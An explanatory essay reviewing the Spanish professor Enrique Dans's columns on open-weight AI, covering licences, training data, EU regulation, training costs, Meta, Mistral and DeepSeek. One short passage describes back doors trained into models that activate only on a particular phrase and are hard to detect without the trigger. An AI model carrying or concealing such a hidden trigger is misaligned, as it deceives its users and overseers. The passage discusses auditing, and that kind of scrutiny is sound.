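# Enrique Dans on open-source and open-weight AI

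## Who is Enrique Dans, and what makes an AI model "open"?

Enrique Dans is a Spanish professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid, where he has taught since 1990. He holds a doctorate in management from UCLA, and his academic papers are mostly about how information technology affects companies and newspapers. Since 2023 he has argued that anyone should be able to run and adapt AI models, because he fears what a few companies would do with sole control of them.

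Dans has posted on his Spanish-language blog every day since 2003. On his CV, he reports that the blog gets more than ten thousand visits a day and that his English articles on the platform Medium have about 71,000 readers, as of August 2025. He writes a weekly column for Invertia, the business section of the Spanish online newspaper El Español, and sat on the paper's board from 2015 to 2020. He wrote for American managers in Forbes until 2021 and has done so in Fast Company since 2025. He is also a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington. His CV lists an undated role as "Key Opinion Leader" at Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, which may be relevant to readers of his columns on Chinese AI.

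### What a downloaded model allows

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. The developer's computers feed it text, compare its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve later guesses. After training, the numbers no longer change. They are stored in a very large file, which a fairly short program combines with a user's question to produce an answer. Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights, and the smallest model in the same family has 3 billion.

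Most companies that sell frontier models, the most capable models of their time, never release the weights. Customers use these closed models through an API, an interface that sends each request to the company's machines and returns the answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download. Nolan (2026) similarly explains in the Fortune article *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that anyone can download, inspect and modify an open-weight model, whereas they can access a closed model only through the company's products or API.

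The clearest benefit is privacy. Meta tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a copy of Llama, its older family of models, once they have downloaded it. Dans made this point to Spanish companies in *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a column on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He wrote that a firm could install DeepSeek's model on its own platform "para no enviar información a absolutamente nadie" (so as to send information to absolutely nobody). This applies only to downloaded models, since someone who uses DeepSeek's phone app sends their questions to DeepSeek's servers, much as a ChatGPT user sends them to OpenAI's.

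Running an open model also takes hardware. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), a compressed copy of the largest Mistral 3 model runs on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 or H100 chips. A bank can buy or rent such a server, but a household will need a smaller model, such as one from the Muse Glimmer family, which Meta released in August 2026 to run on a laptop.

A user who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new task or changes its behaviour. It starts from the existing weights and needs far fewer examples than the original training. For example, Meta lets developers fine-tune Llama 4 for languages beyond the twelve it officially supports. Dans imagines a firm running a model on its own machines that it has "enriquecido" (enriched) with all its data, which could mean fine-tuning the model or connecting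 it to the firm's documents. Some suppliers of closed models have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the altered model stays on their servers.

Distillation is a different technique, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from its larger Muse Spark. Since distillation requires only outputs, a rival can try it on a closed model through the API, without access to the weights. This is one of OpenAI and Anthropic's complaints about Chinese developers.

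A researcher who has the model file can also inspect the model by measuring what happens inside it while it answers. They can repeat a test without asking permission, as many times as they can afford the electricity.

A downloaded model file does not expire, but a supplier can raise the price of an API, swap the model behind it or switch it off. Dans objects to this in *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al código abierto* (2026) ("The empire of black boxes discovers the fear of open source"), where he writes of models shut behind an expensive API under "condiciones cambiantes y arbitrarias" (changing and arbitrary conditions). Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B on its download page and points people to a later version, but anyone who saved the old one still has it and can keep using it if the licence allows.

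### Two licences compared

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. Mistral AI released all the Mistral 3 models under Apache 2.0, a software licence published by the Apache Software Foundation in 2004 and used by thousands of ordinary programs. The Llama terms compared below come from Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and the use policy that forms part of it.

| Point | Llama 4 | Mistral 3 (Apache 2.0) |
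|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta, which may refuse | Anyone |
| For what | Lawful purposes that fit Meta's use policy; running critical infrastructure does not | Any purpose |
| Users based in the EU | No rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) | Same rights as everyone else |
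| Passing the model on | Enclose the licence and a notice; display "Built with Llama" | Enclose the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files |
| Training another model on its outputs | Meta permits it, but the name of any such model on release must begin with "Llama" | No condition |
| Suing the developer | All rights end for a user who claims in court that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property | Only the patent licence ends, and only after a patent suit over the released work |
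| How the licence ends | Meta may end it if the user breaks a term; the user must then delete the model | The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable for those who keep to its terms |

The 700 million user clause is the most famous restriction, but it is narrower than it sounds and will affect hardly any reader of Dans's column. Meta counts the users of everything a company and its affiliates offer, including products that don't use Llama, but only for the month before the model's release. A start-up that passes the threshold two years later keeps its rights. The clause dates from Llama 2. Robison (2023) noted at the time, in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, that it seemed to exclude Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat, and quoted a Gartner analyst who saw it as a way to keep large competitors from profiting from Meta's work.

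The European restriction matters far more to them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to any multimodal model from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models Meta released, both take images as well as text. A company in Madrid may therefore use a product somebody else has built on them, but has no licence to build its own. It can, however, download the weights of Mistral Large 3 and use them as it likes.

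The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta's use of the term "open source" from Llama 2 onwards. Its definition forbids a licence to discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6). *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that the limit on large companies breaks the first rule and the use policy breaks the second, and that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The organisation defends the second rule on the grounds that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for, and argues that Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence had prohibited those uses. Meta's policy rules out some plainly useful work, including Meta's own example of an electricity company that would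 like to use Llama to help manage a city's grid.

The Open Source Initiative's follow-up on the Llama 3 models, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, repeated the charge and added that Meta now excluded everyone in the European Union, although the restriction covered only the multimodal models. The rest of the objection holds. Meta answers that its licence balances open access with protection against misuse. That gives the use policy some justification, though a licence will hardly stop anyone planning a crime, but the 700 million clause has nothing to do with misuse. On its FAQ page, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it has a "bespoke commercial license".

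Meta has since changed course on this, releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the license as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

### The training data

A good licence settles what people may do with a model's weights, but it doesn't show how the developer made them. Ordinary open-source software provides both permission and explanation, because it comes with the source code from which the program is built. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and the code that processed it, which together produce the weights. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that people can run open weights and train them further, but denies that the weights are transparent, because people receive the product of the process without seeing the process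 itself.

Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require all of the data itself.

Mistral 3 therefore escapes the complaint about Llama and meets another. The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch academic project, grades models by how much their developers publish. On the day of the release Liesenfeld (2025) wrote there that Mistral AI had put out weights and kept the training data "under wraps", and that without documented data true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible. He called it "open-washing", and found it the more jarring because Mistral AI had recently signed a letter in favour of open data. His worry is also about attention: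 models like this one crowd out more open projects such as Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. (Llama 4 fares no better here. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) found no datasheet for it, that is, no document describing its data.)

Liesenfeld's "impossible" is too strong for performance, since anyone with the weights can test the model, but the results can be hard to interpret. Mistral AI reports that its 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 85% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The problems had been public since February of that year, and the model came out in December. It may have seen some of them in training, and an outsider who has only the weights cannot rule that out. Liesenfeld's claim is stronger for compliance. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her book can try to get the model to reproduce passages, but if she fails, she has learned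 very little.

How much this matters depends on what a person wants from openness. With the weights and a permissive licence, a firm can keep its data private, adapt the model to its business and hold a copy nobody can take away. A regulator, or a citizen who wonders what the model has been taught to leave out, needs more than the weights and a licence.

### What Dans calls these models

Dans wants openness for both kinds of reason, and he usually calls it "open source". In *El futuro ecosistema de la IA* (2023), an early column on the subject, he hoped for alternatives that were "open source, de código abierto". He took the idea from software and had in mind communities of creators building algorithms together. In *El avance de la inteligencia artificial y sus complejas implicaciones*, Dans (2025) reported that DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 "en código abierto y con una licencia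 MIT" (as open source and with an MIT licence). The MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. But DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, and the European Open Source AI Index rated DeepSeek only a little more open than Llama and far less open than OLMo, a model from the American institute Ai2.

His July 2026 column on the empire of black boxes also has "código abierto" (open source) in its title, and in it he praises Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen and the DeepSeek family. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro as open-weight. Dans uses the term "modelos de pesos abiertos" (open-weight models) once in the column, when he reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others oppose restrictions. Elsewhere he mostly writes "modelos abiertos" (open models), which doesn't specify whether he means open-source or open-weight.

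Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos con pesos abiertos* notes that "open source" is a common name for open weights, and Mistral AI uses both terms in a single announcement. This loose usage does no harm in most of what Dans writes, because his point is about price or independence, and open weights are enough for both.

It does harm in one place, his 2023 claim that open source, in the case of algorithms, is "una de las mejores garantías contra la manipulación" (one of the best guarantees against manipulation). The claim is fair for software, because anyone who suspects a trick can read the code, but nobody can read 675 billion model weights that way. A tester can ask a Chinese model about Tiananmen and see whether it avoids the question. A back door is harder to find, because it is a behaviour that a developer or an intruder has trained into the model and that appears only after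 a particular phrase or input. Testers who do not know the trigger may never find it, though the training data would give them somewhere to look.

Dans has moved towards this view. In *China no quiere conquistar el mundo*, Dans (2026) still writes of China's bet on "código abierto" (open source), but he warns that an open model is not guaranteed to be free of back doors, censorship or political dependence. He asks for audits and transparency, but does not say whether auditors should get the training data.

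## Why does Dans want AI kept out of the hands of a few companies?

Dans made his case in two 2023 columns, about half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On 17 May he asked whether a few companies would end up owning the algorithms that everybody uses. On 14 June he returned to the question in *Algoritmos propios o ajenos* ("Your own algorithms or someone else's") and gave much the same answer (Dans, 2023).

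Dans argues from the history of "Web 2.0", the name given in the 2000s to sites such as Facebook and YouTube whose visitors supply the content. He writes that these sites promised to let everyone take part, but people first had to open an account with one of a few companies and hand over their data. The data made those companies some of the most powerful in the world. Their recommendation algorithms then chose what people saw, to keep them on the site and clicking on advertisements, and so radicalised them or confirmed what they already believed. Dans blames the companies for abuses ranging from electoral manipulation to genocide. He names no cases, but presumably has in mind Cambridge Analytica and the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

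Dans thinks AI could repeat this because algorithms are easy to manipulate. Whoever owns the most widely used ones can distort how people see the world, and he argues that accepting big tech's control of AI amounts to saying "pensaremos lo que ellos nos dejen pensar" (we will think what they let us think). But in 2023 he doubted that a few companies would gain that control. The barriers to building algorithms were falling, so he expected that many people would build them and that open-source alternatives would appear, as they had in software. He thought only bad regulation could hand the field to a few corporations.

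The analogy works well for data. Dans reports that by June 2023 some companies had forbidden their staff to use ChatGPT because they didn't know whether OpenAI would train on what people typed, while others told employees to enter plenty of praise for the company and its products. The analogy works less well for lock-in. People stayed on Facebook because their friends were there, but a chatbot answers just as well if nobody else you know uses it. Dans (2025) later warns, in *La nueva guerra no es por los clics* ("The new war is not over clicks"), that if our digital conversation ends up shut inside one ecosystem, our dependence on it becomes structural. An assistant that remembers two years of a person's conversations is harder to leave than a search engine.

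### In what sense is openness safer?

Dans worries about the companies that own AI. On his account, Microsoft, Google, Meta and probably OpenAI tell the public that AI is very difficult, that only they can afford the specialists, and that it is so dangerous that only they can control it. He considers this a sales pitch, and he fears that a regulator will believe it and approve only the algorithms of companies that had already abused search engines and social networks. He is not arguing that open models are less likely to escape human control. In the June column, he dismisses the fear of algorithms attacking us "como si fueran tostadores enfurecidos" (as if they were enraged toasters) as alarmist, but offers no argument.

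Dans may well be right about the companies' motive. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, and Dans doesn't examine whether this one is true. He also doesn't discuss people who might download a model to do harm.

Openness could protect people from a manipulative owner by letting them inspect a model or choose a different one. Inspection is less effective for model weights than for ordinary code, and choice is the stronger part of Dans's argument. If several good models are free to download, a company that slants its own gives customers a reason to leave. He relied on this in February 2025, when he wrote that more companies from more countries, and more companies contributing to open-source repositories, would mean more diversity and a better chance of escaping big tech. He added that what a model leaves out may disappear from our collective memory.

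Having several AI models available mostly protects people who actually choose among them. A newspaper can compare four models before picking one for its archive, but a voter who asks whatever assistant came with her phone doesn't benefit from the three she has never heard of. The harm Dans describes in Web 2.0 was done to people like her.

### Have the barriers fallen?

Dans's evidence in May 2023 was how quickly competitors had appeared. Soon after OpenAI released its image generator Dall·E, others followed, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and many companies were applying algorithms to practically anything. This is weaker evidence than he thinks. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, but Midjourney is a closed service, and a start-up that sends its customers' requests to OpenAI adds to the number of companies without reducing OpenAI's control.

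Better evidence was available in a leaked memo by a Google engineer, which the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published thirteen days before Dans's column. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau. The memo, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. But in another extract, hosted by the Turin research centre Nexa, Sernau wrote that most of this innovation was happening on top of Meta's architecture, after a Meta model had leaked, and that this made Meta the one clear winner. The $100 covered the adaptation of a model that Meta had already paid to train.

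A rough calculation shows how far apart these costs are. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). If a firm fine-tunes a model of 27 billion weights on ten million tokens, about the length of seventy-five novels, that takes about 1.6 × 10^18 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip, at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, finishes in a little over an hour, which costs two or three dollars if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Even if failed attempts, repeated passes over the data and poor efficiency multiplied the bill by fifty, it would be little more than a hundred dollars. The firm will spend far more on preparing the data and checking the result.

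Training a model from scratch with 10^25 operations would take the same chip about seven million hours and cost around $14 million. That covers only the final training run, as does the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for one of its models at the same hourly rate. A developer must also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. Some frontier models have used more than ten times as much computation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

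Running a finished model has become cheap too. In November 2026, Willison ran Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop.

So the premise is true of adapting and running models, but not of training the best ones. The price of any given level of ability keeps falling, but the best models keep improving, and the companies that make them spend more each year to keep up. Dans wrote in June 2023 that anyone with the right tools could now make "sus propios algoritmos" (their own algorithms), which is true if fine-tuning somebody else's model counts as making one.

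He soon began to allow for the difference. Dans (2024), in *De modelos a agentes* ("From models to agents"), described the race of 2022 as a game for large, well-capitalised companies. He thought it was ending because the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more weights, data and training, seemed to have reached a ceiling. The next contest would be over agents, programs that use a model to carry out whole tasks, and ingenuity would matter more there than data and cloud budgets. But developers found further gains, partly through new training methods, and kept spending. His point about agents has held up better, since a small firm can build one on a model it did not train. By February 2025, Dans was telling readers that companies in general don't try to compete with the makers of models, but install a model and replace it when a better one comes along.

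That is sound business advice, but it leaves them dependent on someone else's willingness to release the weights. They also need chips. Pablo-Martí, Kaszowska-Mojsa and Santos (2025) are optimistic about European open models in *La ventana de difusión en la inteligencia artificial*, but they concede that Europe still depends on others for advanced hardware.

### Would the EU have outlawed community models?

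In May 2023 Dans thought the most immediate danger was the EU's draft AI Act. He wrote that it would oblige anyone who put an algorithm on the market to license it and certify that it posed no possible risk. He said this clause alone would practically rule out generative models built in the open by communities of creators, and he hoped someone in the EU would have the common sense to amend it.

Two committees of the European Parliament had agreed a new text six days earlier. It created duties for providers of "foundation models", broad models that others adapt to many tasks. As Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) lists them, a provider would have to do the following before release:

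- show by testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- examine its data sources for bias
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, safety and cybersecurity
- meet sustainability standards
- write extensive technical documentation
- register the model in an EU database

Dans overstated what the draft required. The list above includes no licence and no certificate from an outside body, and "reasonably foreseeable" risks are far fewer than all possible ones. The proposal did provide for conformity assessments, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

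He was closer to the truth about its likely effect. The text exempted open-source AI components, but not foundation models. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, found that the duties would be very hard for all but the largest players to meet and would put "regulatory moats" around big tech. It counted the word "appropriate" six times in one article, which volunteers would struggle to interpret without a lawyer. According to Alier's *Organizations linked to free software ask the EU*, Creative Commons, GitHub and Hugging Face also asked for changes. The big companies would have been affected too. *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, concluded that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once, although OpenAI and Google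 could have paid for the paperwork.

However, Recital 12b, reproduced in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), says that making open-source components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. On that reading, a community could have published its model without taking on any obligations under the Act. A recital only helps to interpret a law, though, and Stability AI objected in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that the binding articles did not say the same. Stability AI had an obvious interest in the matter, but Open Future found the same contradiction.

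Parliament adopted the text on the day Dans's second column appeared, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Free Software Foundation Europe did not share his alarm. In *EU: Majority for AI Act – and safeguards for Free Software* (2023), it praised the vote for showing how to regulate free software meaningfully. It wanted the law to protect developers and place responsibility on those who profit from their work.

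### What the law requires now

The Act came into force in August 2024 and gave open developers most of what they had wanted. Article 2(12), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI.

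General-purpose models are covered separately by Article 53, which requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on the model. A developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free licence is exempt from both duties, but must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The summary partly fills the gap that Liesenfeld complained of in Mistral 3, though it reveals much less than the data itself would. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, so Meta's Llama 4 licence would have trouble qualifying because of its exclusions.

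The relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, the amount used for the $14 million model in the calculation above. The developer must then test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply "regardless of how permissive your licence is", according to AI Tech Connect's *What changes on 2 August 2026*.

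A community that fine-tunes a model for a few hundred dollars is far below that threshold, so Dans's prediction has not come true. But the models that do cross it are the ones most able to compete with the few companies he fears. A developer with $14 million for chips can presumably pay for testing too, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so the duty to reduce risks is harder to meet for an open model than for a closed one.

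In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing most high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) explains, the amendment did not suspend the obligations on general-purpose models. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act has since 2 December 2026 banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable without significant technical modification and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Open releases are not exempt, although according to a recital, the corrections expected of a provider should take account of how it released the system. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the changes, lists these bans under the highest tier of fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover.

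The other provision, which may be more awkward, requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside it. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools and components does not cover general-purpose models, even those released under a free licence. It is hard to see how a supplier could sign agreements with strangers who download its model from a public site.

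### Did he change his mind?

Dans still feared this concentration in November 2025, but his account of its cause had changed. In *Con OpenAI repetimos la historia de las Big Tech* ("With OpenAI we are repeating the history of Big Tech"), Dans (2025) wrote that investment in data centres, specialised chips and exclusive talent was raising the barriers to entry "brutalmente" (brutally). In 2023 he had written that they were evidently falling, a reversal he does not mention. He also had a new worry, that so many businesses might come to rely on OpenAI that its failure would make them fail too. A company running a downloaded model on its own servers would keep working, which makes this one of the better arguments for open weights, but Dans doesn't make that connection or mention open source in the column. He asks that AI be "distribuida" (distributed) as well as controlled, and that Spain and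 Europe make sure they compete and diversify as well as regulate.

In December, Time magazine named the "architects of AI" its people of the year. In *No, esos no son los “arquitectos” de la inteligencia artificial*, Dans (2025) objected that the choice made it seem normal for a few unelected executives to hold such power. The column is more about democracy than markets. He argues that companies that work only for profit are designing the "infraestructura cognitiva" (cognitive infrastructure) of the future, while their lobbyists weaken any serious regulation and regulators too often fail to act. He calls for more politics and stronger institutions that can set limits and protect rights, but again does not mention open source.

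Dans had thus come to see the regulator he feared in 2023 as part of the solution. His views were more consistent than this suggests, because he had already called regulation the key in May 2023, asking only for care, and he still listed regulatory capture among the risks in November 2025. But his emphasis had changed greatly, and the change lasted into spring 2026. In *Cae mal la inteligencia artificial* ("People dislike artificial intelligence"), Dans (2026) called for AI to be regulated, audited and made to serve explicit social goals, so that nobody can expropriate the future.

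Dans made open models central to his writing again in July 2026, with his column on the empire of black boxes. By then the case for them could no longer rest on his original premise. If only rich companies can train a strong model, a community can no longer count on building its own, and the models it can run depend on which of those companies choose to give their weights away.

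## What does he say about Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers?

Dans has been suspicious of Meta and hopeful about Mistral AI, and he was at first enthusiastic about DeepSeek. He seems to have written much more about the Chinese developers than about the other two.

### Meta

In June 2023 Dans listed Meta among the companies that wanted to keep AI to themselves. This description already fitted Meta's policy badly, because the company had given researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, a release that Fortune (2023) called open-source. It fitted worse five weeks later, in July, when Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use too. According to Fortune (2024), two earlier open releases had backfired and opinion inside the company was split, so Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made the decision himself.

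Dans gave a better account on 29 July 2026, when he wrote that each company in the dispute over Chinese models "habla de principios universales, pero protege un balance muy concreto" (speaks of universal principles, but protects a very specific balance sheet). Nvidia sells the chips that any model runs on, and Microsoft sells cloud capacity. He thinks Meta doesn't want its products to depend on an AI layer that its competitors control.

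Zuckerberg has said much the same. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. Zuckerberg's 2024 essay on open source also complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, which matches the fear Dans attributes to him.

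But a company that opens its models out of self-interest may close them when its interests change. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans at everything, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, whose reception had been "middling". Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. In August Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer and said it also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. In an essay published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control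 powerful AI.

Dans had made that argument three years earlier, but Zuckerberg's principles seem unlikely to explain these turns. Safety concerns don't explain them well either, since the models of August 2026 were more capable than those that had made him cautious, though Zuckerberg could reply that none of them is superintelligent. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its work away, and Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

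Dans's explanation is sound, but he doesn't draw the awkward conclusion from it. When he counted Meta among the defenders of open weights, twelve days before Muse Glimmer, he didn't mention that Meta's best model was closed. In April 2026, a firm that had built its products on Llama could keep its copy, but it didn't know whether Meta would ever give it a better model.

### Mistral

Dans would also like to see European suppliers. In *Europa también puede crear inteligencia artificial* ("Europe can create artificial intelligence too"), Dans (2025) disputes the idea that Europe only regulates what others invent. His main example is Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators with fewer than fifty employees, which was negotiating an investment at a valuation of four billion dollars. His second is Mistral AI, which he calls a great promise in language models. He praises its record funding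 rounds and its collaboration with other European start-ups.

Mistral AI interests Dans in this column because it is European, and its "enfoque colaborativo" (collaborative approach) strengthens the idea of a European ecosystem. He doesn't mention that anyone can download its models. He compares Black Forest Labs' open approach to free software, but doesn't make that comparison for Mistral AI.

Three months later, Dans (2026) was gloomier. He wrote in *La nueva geopolítica tecnológica ya no va de Estados Unidos contra China* ("The new geopolitics of technology is no longer about the United States against China") that Europe still had no global technology champions and depended more and more on models trained and controlled abroad. He called it reckless to rely on a single supplier or jurisdiction, and asked for European computing capacity. He didn't mention Mistral AI, although it had released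 Mistral 3 the month before.

Both columns have a point. Mistral AI can train a large model, but heise online's *Mistral 3* reports that it did so on about 3,000 H200 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Mistral is now trying to supply some of the capacity that Dans asked for. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announces plans for up to one gigawatt by 2030, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Mistral sells that capacity, so it has a commercial interest in telling Europeans they need it.

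Oddly, Dans's column on the empire of black boxes doesn't mention Mistral AI. Every model he praises there as cheap, open and good enough is Chinese.

### What DeepSeek's model cost

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. In *Deepseek y la supremacía del código abierto* ("DeepSeek and the supremacy of open source"), Dans (2025) called it more powerful than OpenAI's o1 and said it had cost only six million dollars to train, 3% of the cost of comparable models. In his column of 29 January, he put the share at 3% to 5% and added that DeepSeek had used about ten thousand Nvidia chips, obtained despite American restrictions.

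"More powerful" was too strong, since in DeepSeek's own tests R1 narrowly beat o1 on a mathematics competition (79.8% to 79.2%) but lost on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%). IBM's *DeepSeek* says more cautiously that R1 rivals o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning, and calls this remarkable for an open model.

The six million is roughly the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3, the model it turned into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that second step at about $294,000. The percentages are much less certain, because OpenAI never published a figure for o1. A share of 3% to 5% would imply that OpenAI spent between $120 million and $200 million. Bain, the consulting firm, compares DeepSeek's six million with $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which would be 6% to 7.5%, but warns that the two are not exactly equivalent.

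Dans's number of chips was too high. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. He may have been thinking of an older cluster of about ten thousand chips owned by DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek also didn't need to smuggle H800s, because Nvidia designed them to comply with the American export rules of 2022 and sold them legally in China until Washington tightened the rules a year later.

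### How a mixture of experts saves computation

DeepSeek's figure surprised many people, but it is plausible, and the main reason is a design called a mixture of experts. A language model consists of layers, and in an ordinary model every token passes through all the weights of each layer. In a mixture of experts, the developer splits the largest part of most layers into many small networks, the "experts", and uses only a few of them at a time. In V3 it works like this:

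1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers.
2. A small network called a router computes a score for each of the layer's 256 experts.
3. The program runs the eight experts with the highest scores, along with one that it runs for every token, and skips the other 248.
4. It combines their results, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passes the sum to the next layer, where another router makes a new selection.

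As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process any one token, and Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion of 675 billion. The name "expert" is a little misleading. The model selects experts for each token at each layer, and an expert's specialty seldom matches a subject such as law or medicine, although heise online explains that the expert in the relevant field answers the question.

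The method used above for training costs also gives an estimate of the saving. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If we count only the active weights, that takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and costs about $4.6 million, not far below what DeepSeek reported. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would have cost about $83 million.

The design saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Willison says DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion weights, is 690 gigabytes. A firm therefore still needs an expensive server to run such a model, even though computing each answer takes little work.

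Dans names three more of DeepSeek's techniques in July 2026. Latent attention stores a compressed record of the text so far, which saves memory in long conversations. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. The third technique has the model answer the same question many times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, which removes the need for a second large model to judge them. He correctly describes the result as statistics, mathematics and optimisation rather than magic.

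He also thinks American export controls brought it about, because a company that can't buy ten times as many chips has to think harder. There is some evidence for this. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to work around that. However, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls may have both made DeepSeek more inventive and held it back.

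Dans also concluded in January 2025 that open source is "simplemente superior" (simply superior) for developing anything. R1 is poor evidence for that, because DeepSeek's own staff built it, using published research, and gave it away when it was finished. Outsiders could improve it afterwards, but they had no part in making it cheap.

### Was Nvidia in trouble?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history to that point, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Two days later, Dans wrote that if developers could get results like DeepSeek's with far fewer chips, Nvidia's sales would "indudablemente" (undoubtedly) fall. The following week he mocked the market's "reacciones alocadas" (crazy reactions) and analysts who love easy narratives, without mentioning that he had offered one himself.

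His second thought was better. In a study for the French institute Ifri, Pajot (2025) called DeepSeek a serious contender and the market panic temporary. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57 billion, 62% more than a year earlier. Developers used DeepSeek's methods to train stronger models on the same number of chips, and people asked more questions as answers became cheaper. Reasoning models such as R1 also write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they need more computation per question than the models they replaced.

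Dans still holds a milder version of the idea. In *La apertura que Silicon Valley quiere cerrar* ("The openness that Silicon Valley wants to close") (2026), he says that Chinese methods cast doubt on the supposed inevitability of America's gigantic investments. He may still be right about some of the spending, but spending kept growing in the year after R1 despite cheap Chinese models.

### Chinese censorship and dependence on China

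Dans knew from the start that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese government's restrictions. In a January 2025 column, he wrote that this would bother only people who ask about Tiananmen or the Uyghur minority, and would not matter to the great majority of companies, which want a good model at a reasonable price. He ended the column by asking readers whether they would rather align with frugal, efficient China or with a bully called Trump.

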